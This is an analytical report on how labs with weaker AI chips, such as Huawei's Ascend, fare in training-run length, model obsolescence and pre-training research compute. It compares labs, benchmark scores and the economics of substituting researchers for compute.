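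Past runs by labs with less compute broadly fit this pattern. Huawei published its PanGu-Σ model in March 2023, within a week of GPT-4. Training took 100 days, close to GPT-4's 95, but used about 2% of the compute. Some labs trained for longer. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi spent 180 days training Falcon-180B, which came out six months after GPT-4, but still used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. In 2025 South Korea's LG trained EXAONE 4.0 for 133 days with less than 1% of Grok-3's compute. These runs were at most twice as long as those of the leading labs, but the gaps in compute were much larger.

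The best length does change if a lab's hardware stops improving. Better algorithms are then the only reason to wait, and the limit rises to 1 ÷ 1.10 years, or about 11 months. Export controls can create roughly this situation. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with US rules, and in Epoch AI's chip price data it offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar throughout 2024 and most of 2025. As buyers elsewhere moved from the H100 to the GB300, the H20's disadvantage against Nvidia's main chip grew from a factor of about 3 to more than 7.

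Even so, a lab that can't upgrade its hardware would gain less than 3% by training for 11 months instead of 8.6, and its main problem is that its hardware falls further behind every year.

### Aiming for a fixed target

A lab may care less about a deadline than about reaching a certain level, such as that of a rival's existing model. The 1999 formula fits this case better. If the run would take *N* years when started today, and *N* is longer than 1 ÷ *g*, the lab finishes earliest by waiting for:

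**best wait = (1 ÷ g) × ln(gN)**

After the wait, the run takes 1 ÷ *g*. The next table applies this to a cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, using the earlier estimates of its training time. It assumes that the lab can replace the cluster with an equally expensive one when the run starts, and that hardware and algorithms improve at Emberson and Edelman's rates.

| Target | Run time if started now | Best wait | Run time after the wait | Total |
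|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a run of Kimi K3's size | 1.6 months | None | – | 1.6 months |
| Match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.8 months | None | – | 6.8 months |
| Match a run of Grok 4's size | 34 months | 12 months | 8.6 months | 20 months |

The lab should start immediately on the two smaller targets, but it would finish the largest more than a year earlier if it waited to start. By then, better algorithms would let it match the result of today's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run with about a third of the compute.

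If the lab insisted on the full 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only hardware progress could make waiting worthwhile, because better algorithms wouldn't reduce the computation required. The limit on run length would then be 1 ÷ 0.30, or 3.3 years. The run would take 34 months, so the lab should start at once. In practice, few labs would have a reason to insist on a fixed amount of computation, since users care about what the model can do.

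For a lab with a small allocation, a large delivery of chips can matter more than gradual progress. DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Ascends would take about 21 months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while the 160,000 950DTs it plans to install in Inner Mongolia would take about two months. If that site opened in a year, DeepSeek would finish about seven months earlier by waiting for it than by starting now on the smaller cluster.

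### Do labs plan their runs this way?

Labs don't seem to make the trade-off the model describes between newer hardware and longer training. In 2023 a student working with Epoch AI researchers tested the model on 95 training runs, the ones with usable data out of an initial 746. The longest had lasted six months, which fits most versions of the model. But the labs' chips were on average 2.5 years old, which roughly halved the computing power they got per dollar, and the largest runs used even older chips. If labs had bought hardware earlier to gain training time, those that trained for longer in a given year would have had worse hardware, but they didn't.

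Researchers from the open-source group EleutherAI said hardware and software progress was too unpredictable to plan around. The student concluded that the model almost certainly didn't describe how labs chose their run lengths, though its upper limits were still plausible.

Sevilla largely accepted this. He thought developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold, as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace.

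His article gives a reason the limit could hold even if nobody calculates it. Many labs start runs at different times, and in any quarter the largest new model tends to come from the lab whose run was closest to the best length. This comparison applies to labs with similar resources. A lab with a tenth of the compute won't have the largest model whatever it does, but it can still fall behind rivals with the same chips if its runs are too long.

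Using old chips isn't a serious problem for the model either. If a lab's chips are always 2.5 years old, its handicap is constant, so the best length for a training run doesn't change.

### Objections that matter for a lab with few chips

The model assumes a chip has no use after the run, but a lab can use it for other training runs, for experiments or to serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If chips are valuable elsewhere, the lab should count the time a run occupies them, which makes the later months of a long run harder to justify. Extending a run from half the best length to the full length doubles its time on the chips but adds only 21% to the result.

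This is the most important objection for a lab with few chips, because such a lab has the least capacity to spare. It suggests that the lab should keep its training runs well below the limit, even though its hardware makes longer runs tempting.

Uneven hardware progress also matters more for these labs. Sevilla and colleagues assume smooth growth and expect new chip generations to shift the best length by only a few months. In Epoch AI's sales data, performance per dollar grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the best length would be about 10 months at the slow rate and 7 at the fast one.

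A lab waiting for a particular chip can use a simpler rule. If the new chip is *r* times as fast, the lab will finish sooner by waiting when the delay is shorter than (1 − 1 ÷ *r*) times the run on the old chips. For a chip twice as fast, that is half the run. A lab with a 206-day run on Ascend 950s should wait for such a chip if it can have a full cluster running within 103 days, but not if the chips might arrive six months late. Labs that depend on Huawei have to guess both when the chip will launch and how many they will get.

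Adding chips during a run helps because the lab can start with the chips it has and expand as more arrive. This works best if the new chips are the same kind as the old ones, since labs have rarely mixed brands in one run.

In theory, renting changes the calculation most, because a lab that can rent as many chips as it wants should wait until shortly before the deadline and then train on a huge cluster for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues say their model doesn't apply if a run needs only a small part of the capacity available for rent. But a lab that faces export controls can't count on renting that many advanced chips, so this exception applies mostly to labs that don't face them.

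Long runs are also riskier than the model assumes. Sevilla and colleagues compare them to locking up money in a long-term investment when the future is uncertain. Hardware failures add to the risk. When Meta trained OPT on 128 servers in 2021 and 2022, failures kept it from training for more than a day or two at a time. Recovery has improved greatly since then, but it still makes sense for a lab that relies on a large Ascend cluster to plan for a run of three or four months and leave room for it to take longer.

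## How quickly does a model become outdated while it trains?

A model is only slightly out of date after a 49-day training run, but about a generation behind after a nine-month one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmark results into one score. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is about 2 points in 49 days and 10.5 in nine months. A lab can recover some of this gap by training the finished model further.

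### Four ways to fall behind

During a long training run, researchers elsewhere find better methods, and the training data get older. Rivals release stronger models, and the capabilities the lab is aiming for become cheaper to buy from someone else.

| What happens during the run | Yearly rate | In 49 days | In 3 months | In 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods reduce the compute needed for the same result | 3-fold | 14% | 24% | 56% |
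| The training data get older | – | 49 days | 3 months | 9 months |
| The best ECI score rises | 14 points | 1.9 points | 3.5 points | 10.5 points |
| The price of a given benchmark score falls | 13-fold | 29% | 47% | 85% |

Emberson and Edelman estimated the rate for methods. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Using that rate would raise the nine-month figure to 74%.

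Methods improve unevenly, though. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that leading labs regularly find ways to save compute. According to him, many of these cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of 2, and occasionally one by a factor of 10. A lab that starts a long run just before one of the big discoveries falls much further behind than the average rate of improvement suggests.

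OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows how a change of method can overtake a large model. It came out in February 2025 with an ECI score of 137.6, five points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. OpenAI had trained o1, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering. In August, GPT-5 scored 150 with less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI had excellent chips, so this can happen to any lab, but a longer training run leaves more time for a new method to overtake the model.

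Ageing data are a milder problem. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so its newest data were two to three months old at release. If a lab chose all its data at the start of a 49-day run and then took as long as Anthropic to finish the model, the newest data would be about four months old at release. With a nine-month run, they would be almost a year old. The model would know less about recent events and new software libraries, but it could look up many of these on the web, and the lab could add newer text late in the run.

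### How long does a lead last?

Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new model took the ECI record 12 times, or once every 53 days on average. Each record lasted between 16 and 104 days. A training run the size of Kimi K3's on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about as long as a typical record lasts.

Labs hold the lead for longer than their individual models do. In seven of the 12 cases, OpenAI beat its own record. It led for 200 days, lost the record to Google DeepMind for 16 days, led for another 216, lost the record again for 23, and then led for 180 days until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A lab whose hardware allows only one large run a year would find it hard to beat its own record this often with new base models.

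A slow run also falls further behind than it used to. Models without long reasoning improved by only 6 ECI points a year between March 2023 and February 2025, so a nine-month run would have fallen 4.5 points behind instead of 10.5. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* instead dates the change to April 2024, with improvement of about 8 points a year before then and 15 afterwards.

Progress may be speeding up again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record is about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it. They note that AI's contributions to AI research could be accelerating progress, but that this is only one data point. If the pace doubled, the frontier would advance 21 points during a nine-month training run.

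Rivals' hardware improves during the run too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site at the end of a nine-month run would have about 2.4 times the capacity of the largest one at the start.

The two points a model falls behind the frontier in 49 days are within the index's measurement error, but the 10.5 points it falls behind in nine months are not. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which is wider than the frontier's movement in four months. Globaia notes that earlier scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates the index with new models and benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's score, for example, was 166 in September and 169 in November.

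### The months before release

The frontier keeps moving while the lab post-trains and tests the model. Nobody publishes a standard figure for how long this takes, but Opus 5's knowledge cutoff suggests that Anthropic's last stages took no more than two or three months. In three months, the frontier would move 3.5 points. If a model the size of Kimi K3 were trained on the Ascend cluster, the frontier would therefore move 5.4 points between the start of training and release, compared with 3.7 points if it were trained on 50,000 GB300s. With a nine-month training run, the frontier would move 14 points before release, more than the 12.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which came out ten months apart.

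Models trained on the best chips also become outdated during training, so the disadvantage of weaker hardware is only the difference in how outdated the two clusters' models become. The next table compares the clusters for pre-training alone, using the earlier estimates of training time.

| Size of run | Frontier moves during the run on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | On 50,000 GB300s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
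| 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Kimi K3, estimated) | 1.9 points | 0.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9 points | 0.8 points | 7.1 points |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, estimated) | 39 points | 4 points | 35 points |

In September 2026 the top three models on the index were GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The extra delay therefore sets a K3-sized run back by less than the two points between first and second place, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP by more than the four points between first and third. The 35 points in the last row are about the gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5.

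Slow chips can also lengthen the later stages of training. If reinforcement learning took an extra 23 days because the chips generate long answers at half the speed, the frontier would move another 0.9 points.

### The falling price of a fixed level

Even if a model reaches its target, the target may be worth much less by then. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached that score for 0.04 cents per question.

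The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. It drops by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. This hurts a lab that aims at today's frontier, because it will be selling while prices are falling fastest. At the initial rate, the price would fall by 44% during a 49-day training run and by 96% in nine months.

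*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower price decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would still cut the price by 70–82% in nine months. The rate also depends heavily on the test. The same paper cites a study by Erol and colleagues that found yearly declines of 25-fold on one mathematics benchmark and threefold on another.

In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, a lab that took a year to match today's best model would be competing with models its customers could run at home. That is a problem for a company that has to earn back the cost of its chips, but not for a university that trains models for research.

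### OpenAI Five, a run that OpenAI kept updating

OpenAI spent ten months training OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2, as Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During training, OpenAI kept changing the network and the training setup, and the game itself received updates. To keep the model current without restarting after every change, the team transferred the trained parameters to a new version of the system about every two weeks, a process they called surgery.

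The hard part is changing the network without damaging what it has learned. When the team widened a layer, for example, they set the connections leading out of the new units to zero, so the network played exactly as before and could gradually learn to use the new units. Berner and colleagues estimate that starting over after each of about 20 major surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of ten, although they would probably have made fewer changes in that case.

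In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions. The team then trained a new network from scratch with the final setup. This run, called Rerun, took about two months and a fifth of the original compute, and the new network eventually won 98% of its games against the old one.

Surgery had kept the project going, but the updated network was much worse than one trained from scratch. OpenAI did need those ten months to work out the setup that Rerun used. A lab with slow chips can save time by updating a run while its methods are still changing, but once they settle, a shorter new run may give a better model. OpenAI Five was a small network that learned by playing against itself, so these effects may be larger or smaller in language models.

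### What can a lab change in a language model?

During pre-training, a lab can change the data mixture, the batch size and the software that runs the calculations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* separates such improvements from those in the core learning algorithm. FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention, sped up some training setups threefold, and a lab can adopt improvements like this mid-run because they don't change the model's design. The core algorithm improves by an estimated 30% a year. If it is the only part a lab can't update mid-run, a nine-month run wastes about 18% of its compute on old methods, compared with 56% if the lab can't update anything.

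After pre-training, a lab can continue training the model on new text or repeat the post-training. DeepSeek used post-training alone for its 31 July 2026 update of V4-Flash. The updated model scored 154.4 on the ECI, five points above the April preview of the larger V4-Pro. In the 14 weeks between the two releases, the trend for the best models rose by less than four points.

DeepSeek kept updating an older base model, V3, for almost a year. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base, and an updated R1 scored 142.0 in May 2025. After more pre-training and post-training, V3.2 scored 146.5 in December 2025, 13.4 points above the original V3. The frontier trend rose by about 13 points over the same period, so the updates kept DeepSeek from falling further behind. DeepSeek also added a new attention mechanism to V3.2 through further training, much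 like OpenAI's surgery.

Such updates are quick compared with a new run. Meituan's cluster processed a trillion tokens a day for LongCat 2.0. At that rate, each trillion tokens of long texts added for LongCat 2.5 would take a day, or somewhat more because long texts need extra computation.

An update normally can't change the number of parameters or how many of them the model uses for each token. These largely determine what each token costs to generate, so an old model may stay capable but become expensive next to newer, smaller ones. It is also expensive to use further training to replace the knowledge that a larger model would have picked up in pre-training. Moonshot's K2 series seems to have reached these limits in the spring of 2026. K2.6 scored 151.0 on a general index in April and K2.7 Code scored 150.5 in June, although K2.7 Code may have done worse because it specialises in programming.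 The much larger K3 scored 157.3 in July.

### When does ageing outweigh the benefit of a longer run?

A lab whose chips train a tenth as fast can do the full run and finish later, or finish on time with a tenth of the compute. If the delay would lower the model's standing against competing models more than the smaller run would, the main disadvantage of slow hardware is that the model becomes outdated while it trains.

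A rough estimate of what compute is worth on the ECI makes the two options comparable:

1. Better methods are worth about six times as much compute each year, and the compute of frontier runs grows about fivefold.
2. Together they multiply effective compute by 30 a year.
3. The frontier gains 14 points in that time, so each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth 14 ÷ log₁₀ 30, or about 9.5 points.

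At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about eight months to move 9.5 points. If methods improve only threefold a year, tenfold compute adds about 12 points and the break-even delay is ten months. This is similar to the earlier limit on run length, as expected, since both calculations use the same kinds of growth rates.

For a K3-sized run, the delay on the Ascends is 44 days, which the lab should clearly accept. The delay loses 1.7 points, a smaller drawback than having 50,000 chips unavailable for other work. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the delay is six months and loses 7 points, which makes the full run only slightly better than one a tenth of the size. A run as large as Grok 4's would finish two and a half years late, and the lab would do much better with a smaller model.

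How quickly a model becomes outdated also depends on what it is used for. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the new record holder isn't appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. A model for such uses can be several months old without many users noticing. For harder tasks, customers have a reason to switch whenever a stronger model comes out, because current models still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

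A lab can also specialise, since models become outdated faster in some fields than in others. In September, Fable 5.1 trailed GPT-6 Astra on the general index but led it by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Specialising through repeated post-training particularly suits a lab with weak chips, because most of that work is generating answers, the task on which Ascend chips come closest to Nvidia's in speed.

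## How do weaker chips slow the research that comes before a training run?

Weaker chips delay a lab more before the final training run than during it, because developers use most of their computing power for experiments. A lab with chips that are nine times slower has to run fewer experiments, make them smaller or wait longer for each result. Researchers disagree about how much this slows progress, since many important ideas in AI took little computing power to discover.

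### How much computing goes into research?

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing. But two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), published their compute spending on research and development (R&D) when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of that spending went to final training runs and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

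| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu divided each model's training compute by the useful speed of an Nvidia H800 and multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3. They assumed a delay of about three months between the spending and a model's release. OpenAI's total is less certain than the Chinese totals. Epoch AI took it from press reports about figures OpenAI had given investors in September 2024. The figures included a forecast for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread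 its research costs over several years.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the share would be 12% or somewhat more. These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

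Direct measurements from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, show a similar pattern. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the GPU-hours used for the institute's Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Excluding synthetic data, development took 82% of the 8.3 million hours. Its share was 69% in pre-training and over 91% in every stage of post-training. For the institute's earlier models, which had fewer training stages, development took only about half. Each new stage adds data, settings and designs to test.

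The share also depends on how new the design is. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, analysed the logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai. The whole project of building Moshi's language component, which had a fairly standard design, used about 6.5 times the compute of its final run. For the much more novel speech model, the figure was about 40 times. A lab that follows known designs can therefore skip many experiments. Denain and Wu expected the Chinese companies to spend a larger share on final runs for this reason, but only MiniMax fits that pattern.

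A final training run of Kimi K3's size would take an estimated 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs. If the lab does all its work on that cluster and the final run is a fifth of the project's computing, the whole project would take 245 days, or 490 if the run is a tenth. On 50,000 GB300s, the project would take 25 to 50 days. The Ascend figures are somewhat too high, because part of the research consists of generating text, and a GB300 is only about three times as fast as a 950DT at that.

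### Throughput and turnaround

Slow chips reduce a lab's throughput, the number of experiments it can run in a year. They also lengthen its turnaround, the time researchers wait for a result. Throughput matters most when a lab wants to compare many options at once, such as different data mixtures, while turnaround matters most when each test depends on the result of the last one.

Suppose a research question needs six tests, run one after another, that each take five days on strong chips, or 30 days in total. If each test instead used the same number of chips that were nine times slower, the six tests would take 270 days. With four times as many of the slow chips on each test, they would take about 68 days.

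The next table extends this example to a lab with 3,600 chips for research.

| Plan | Chips per test | Tests at once | Days per test | Days for six successive tests | Tests per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong chips | 100 | 36 | 5 | 30 | 2,628 |
| Weak chips, slower tests | 100 | 36 | 45 | 270 | 292 |
| Weak chips, fewer at once | 400 | 9 | 11 | 68 | 292 |
| Weak chips, fewest at once | 900 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 292 |
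| Weak chips, tests a ninth of the size | 100 | 36 | 5 | 30 | 2,628 |

A lab with weak chips can finish each test as quickly as it would with stronger ones by using more chips per test, but it can then run fewer tests at once. To complete as many tests overall, it has to buy more chips or shrink the tests. Adding chips to a test also has limits, because a small model doesn't divide well over 900 chips, and extra chips barely shorten the wait for long answers in reinforcement learning.

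The ninefold handicap comes from estimates for very large clusters, which lose a lot of time to failures and communication. A test on 100 chips would lose less time to both, so the handicap might be closer to the fivefold gap in arithmetic speed. The six tests would then take 150 days.

Researchers also need time to study each result and prepare the next test. If that takes five days per test regardless of the hardware, the six tests take 60 days on strong chips and 300 on weak ones. Chips that are nine times slower therefore make the lab five times slower.

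Weaker chips limit large experiments more than small ones. Kyutai logged 3,534 training runs for the newer parts of Moshi, and 42% of them used less than one GPU-day each. These small runs took a negligible share of the computing, so even a lab with few chips could do them. Another 13% of the runs took 89% of the computing. A lab with weak chips has to cut back mainly on these large runs, which are the most similar to the final training run.

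### When small tests mislead

Shrinking the experiments saves the most time, but what works in a small model may not work equally well in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 29 million parameters to compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, they estimated that switching to an early Transformer recipe cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

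A lab that had only enough compute for the smallest tests would still have noticed that the Transformer was better, but it would have greatly underestimated the gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may even look harmful in small models and help only in large ones. A lab that couldn't run larger tests would discard those methods.

Small tests have misled strong labs too. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. They recommended spending most of any increase on the model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase both equally. The two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the newer one is 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023. Kaplan and colleagues had also left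 some parameters out of their count and used an unsuitable learning-rate schedule, so better small tests could have avoided part of the mistake.

Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave similar gains at every model size. These included changes to the activation function, the way of marking word order, and the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters). A lab with weak chips can probably test such changes on small models and trust the results. But all of these experiments were tiny by current standards, so the claim that the gains stay the same in large models is an extrapolation.

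### Moving code to new chips

A lab that switches from Nvidia to Ascend also has to rewrite or adapt its code. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much work this takes, but job advertisements give some indication. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) studied openings at six Chinese companies in June 2026. ByteDance wanted one specialist to speed up inference with Nvidia's CUDA software and another who ideally knew Ascend and Cambricon chips. A company that uses several kinds of chips needs engineers for each kind, and these engineers are scarce.

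Moving code to the Ascend is a bigger burden for research than for the final run. The final run needs fast code for only one design, but researchers try many designs, and each may need new routines. If a test gives a disappointing result, they have to find out whether the idea was bad or the new code has a bug.

Even on well-supported hardware, mistakes use a lot of compute. Kyutai trained Moshi on H100s, and debugging and failed runs still took almost 14% of its compute. Each mistake wastes more time on a slower chip. An error that shows up after half an hour on a strong chip takes four and a half hours to show up on one nine times slower, which leaves time for one or two attempts in a working day.

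Using both kinds of chips also creates extra work. If a lab experiments on Ascends and keeps its Nvidia chips for the main run, it has to move each successful idea to the Nvidia system and check that it still works.

### What people at Chinese labs say

Lin Junyang, who was technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones and were putting huge amounts of it into next-generation research. In China, meeting daily demand already took up most of the compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report.

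Serving users can make the gap in research compute much larger than the gap in total compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about a quarter of its compute budget on inference in 2024. If a Chinese lab had a tenth of OpenAI's compute and needed three quarters of it to serve users, it would have about a thirtieth of OpenAI's R&D compute.

At the same event, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, offered another explanation. He said Chinese researchers are very good at getting the most out of few GPUs but are unwilling to take risks on a new paradigm. The two problems may be connected, since a lab with little spare compute has good reason to avoid experiments that will probably fail.

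Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited most of the leading Chinese labs and reports in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects, May 2026) that a lack of Nvidia chips for training is holding all of them back. People spoke well of Huawei's chips for inference, and many labs had access to them. Another visitor reached a similar conclusion in *A big lesson of my China visit* (Understanding AI, 2026), which cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry. Both visitors went to Moonshot, so their accounts may partly reflect the same conversations.

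The job postings fit this testimony. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. They can't tell from the postings how much compute each lab has.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was less worried in his investor meeting, if the unconfirmed transcript is accurate. In The Lowdown's translation, he said exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. He said post-training is limited by the time it takes to produce high-quality data, which neither money nor chips would shorten much. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labelling data.

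Liang had a reason to reassure investors, but his account and Lin's could both be true. A lab may need few chips to come up with an idea, but it needs many to test that idea in a large model. Lambert also heard that Chinese labs have trouble buying good training tasks for reinforcement learning and often build their own. More chips wouldn't solve that problem, so compute can't explain the whole difference between Chinese and American research.

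### How much computing do new ideas need?

The best evidence that weaker chips don't seriously slow this research is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s.

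The experiments for the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips from 2016. One H100 at 40% utilization could repeat them in 28 hours. The Transformer, the most valuable innovation in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison, therefore took little compute to discover, even though its full value appeared only at a much larger scale.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's working data across chips, took negligible FLOP to test but used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

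Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. The method leaves out a good deal, however:

- It counts only experiments in the published papers, not the failed attempts before them. In Kyutai's logs, 1,472 of the 3,534 runs failed.
- It omits later work that checked whether an idea holds in larger models, and earlier work that the idea built on.
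- It excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.
- It counts a small improvement the same as the Transformer.

Some of the omissions have the opposite effect. Researchers with little compute would probably design experiments that need less of it and stop unpromising ones earlier, so the experiments in the published papers may have used more compute than necessary.

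Compute requirements have also grown, by a factor of 2.5 a year among innovations that needed substantial training. If this continues, Barnett expects the median for these innovations to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. At the speeds behind the earlier estimates, an experiment of that size would take about 11 days on 1,000 GB300s and 103 days on 1,000 Ascend 950DTs. A lab could wait 103 days to test one idea, but testing six in sequence would take about 20 months, which is too long.

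### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Good researchers can save compute by choosing their experiments carefully. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as compute. If it is well above 1, a lab can make up for a shortage of chips with more researchers, but if it is near zero, extra researchers are of little use without chips for their experiments.

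Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so they looked at how strongly the labs responded by using more compute per researcher:

**ln(research compute ÷ researchers) = elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant**

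This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can easily substitute for each other. But the equation ignores the growing size of frontier models, which increases the compute needed for a realistic experiment. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments a lab had enough compute to run at close to the size of its own training runs. The elasticity was then about zero.

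A simple calculation shows how much the answer matters. It uses Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort and assumes that compute and researchers have equal weight.

| Elasticity | Research effort with a ninth of the compute | Researchers needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 47% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 33% | 9 times as many |
| 0 | 11% | No number is enough |

In the second version, a lab can avoid the loss if it also trains a final model a ninth of the size, because its experiments can then be smaller. The handicap is greatest for a lab that tries to match the largest models.

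The data are too weak to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, one per lab and year, and the staff numbers include people outside research. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on final runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't change the elasticity if the error were the same every year, but the Olmo figures suggest that the ratio shifts as training becomes more complicated.

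*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues including Whitfill and Wu, calls the evidence inconclusive. It suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

Researchers' experience could matter as much as their numbers. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese labs ask technical applicants for an average of 1.6 years of work experience, compared with 5.5 at American labs. If experienced people are better at guessing which experiments are worth running, Chinese labs may find it harder to save compute this way. But Lambert sees an advantage in younger teams, because students adapt quickly to new methods.

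### AI systems that do research

AI could widen the gap because it turns compute into research labor. Chinese labs can hire as many people as their American rivals even with fewer chips, but AI systems that do research need chips to run. A lab with a third of the inference capacity can run only a third as many copies of the same model, and those copies also need chips for their experiments.

Suppose AI did all the research, and a lab ran a third as many copies of the AI as its rival and had a ninth of the experiment compute. These are roughly the handicaps of Ascend chips in generating text and in training, respectively. Under the formula behind the last table, the lab's research effort would be 21% of its rival's with an elasticity of 2.58, 19% with an elasticity of 1, and 11% with an elasticity of 0. With human researchers, the most favorable case was 47%.

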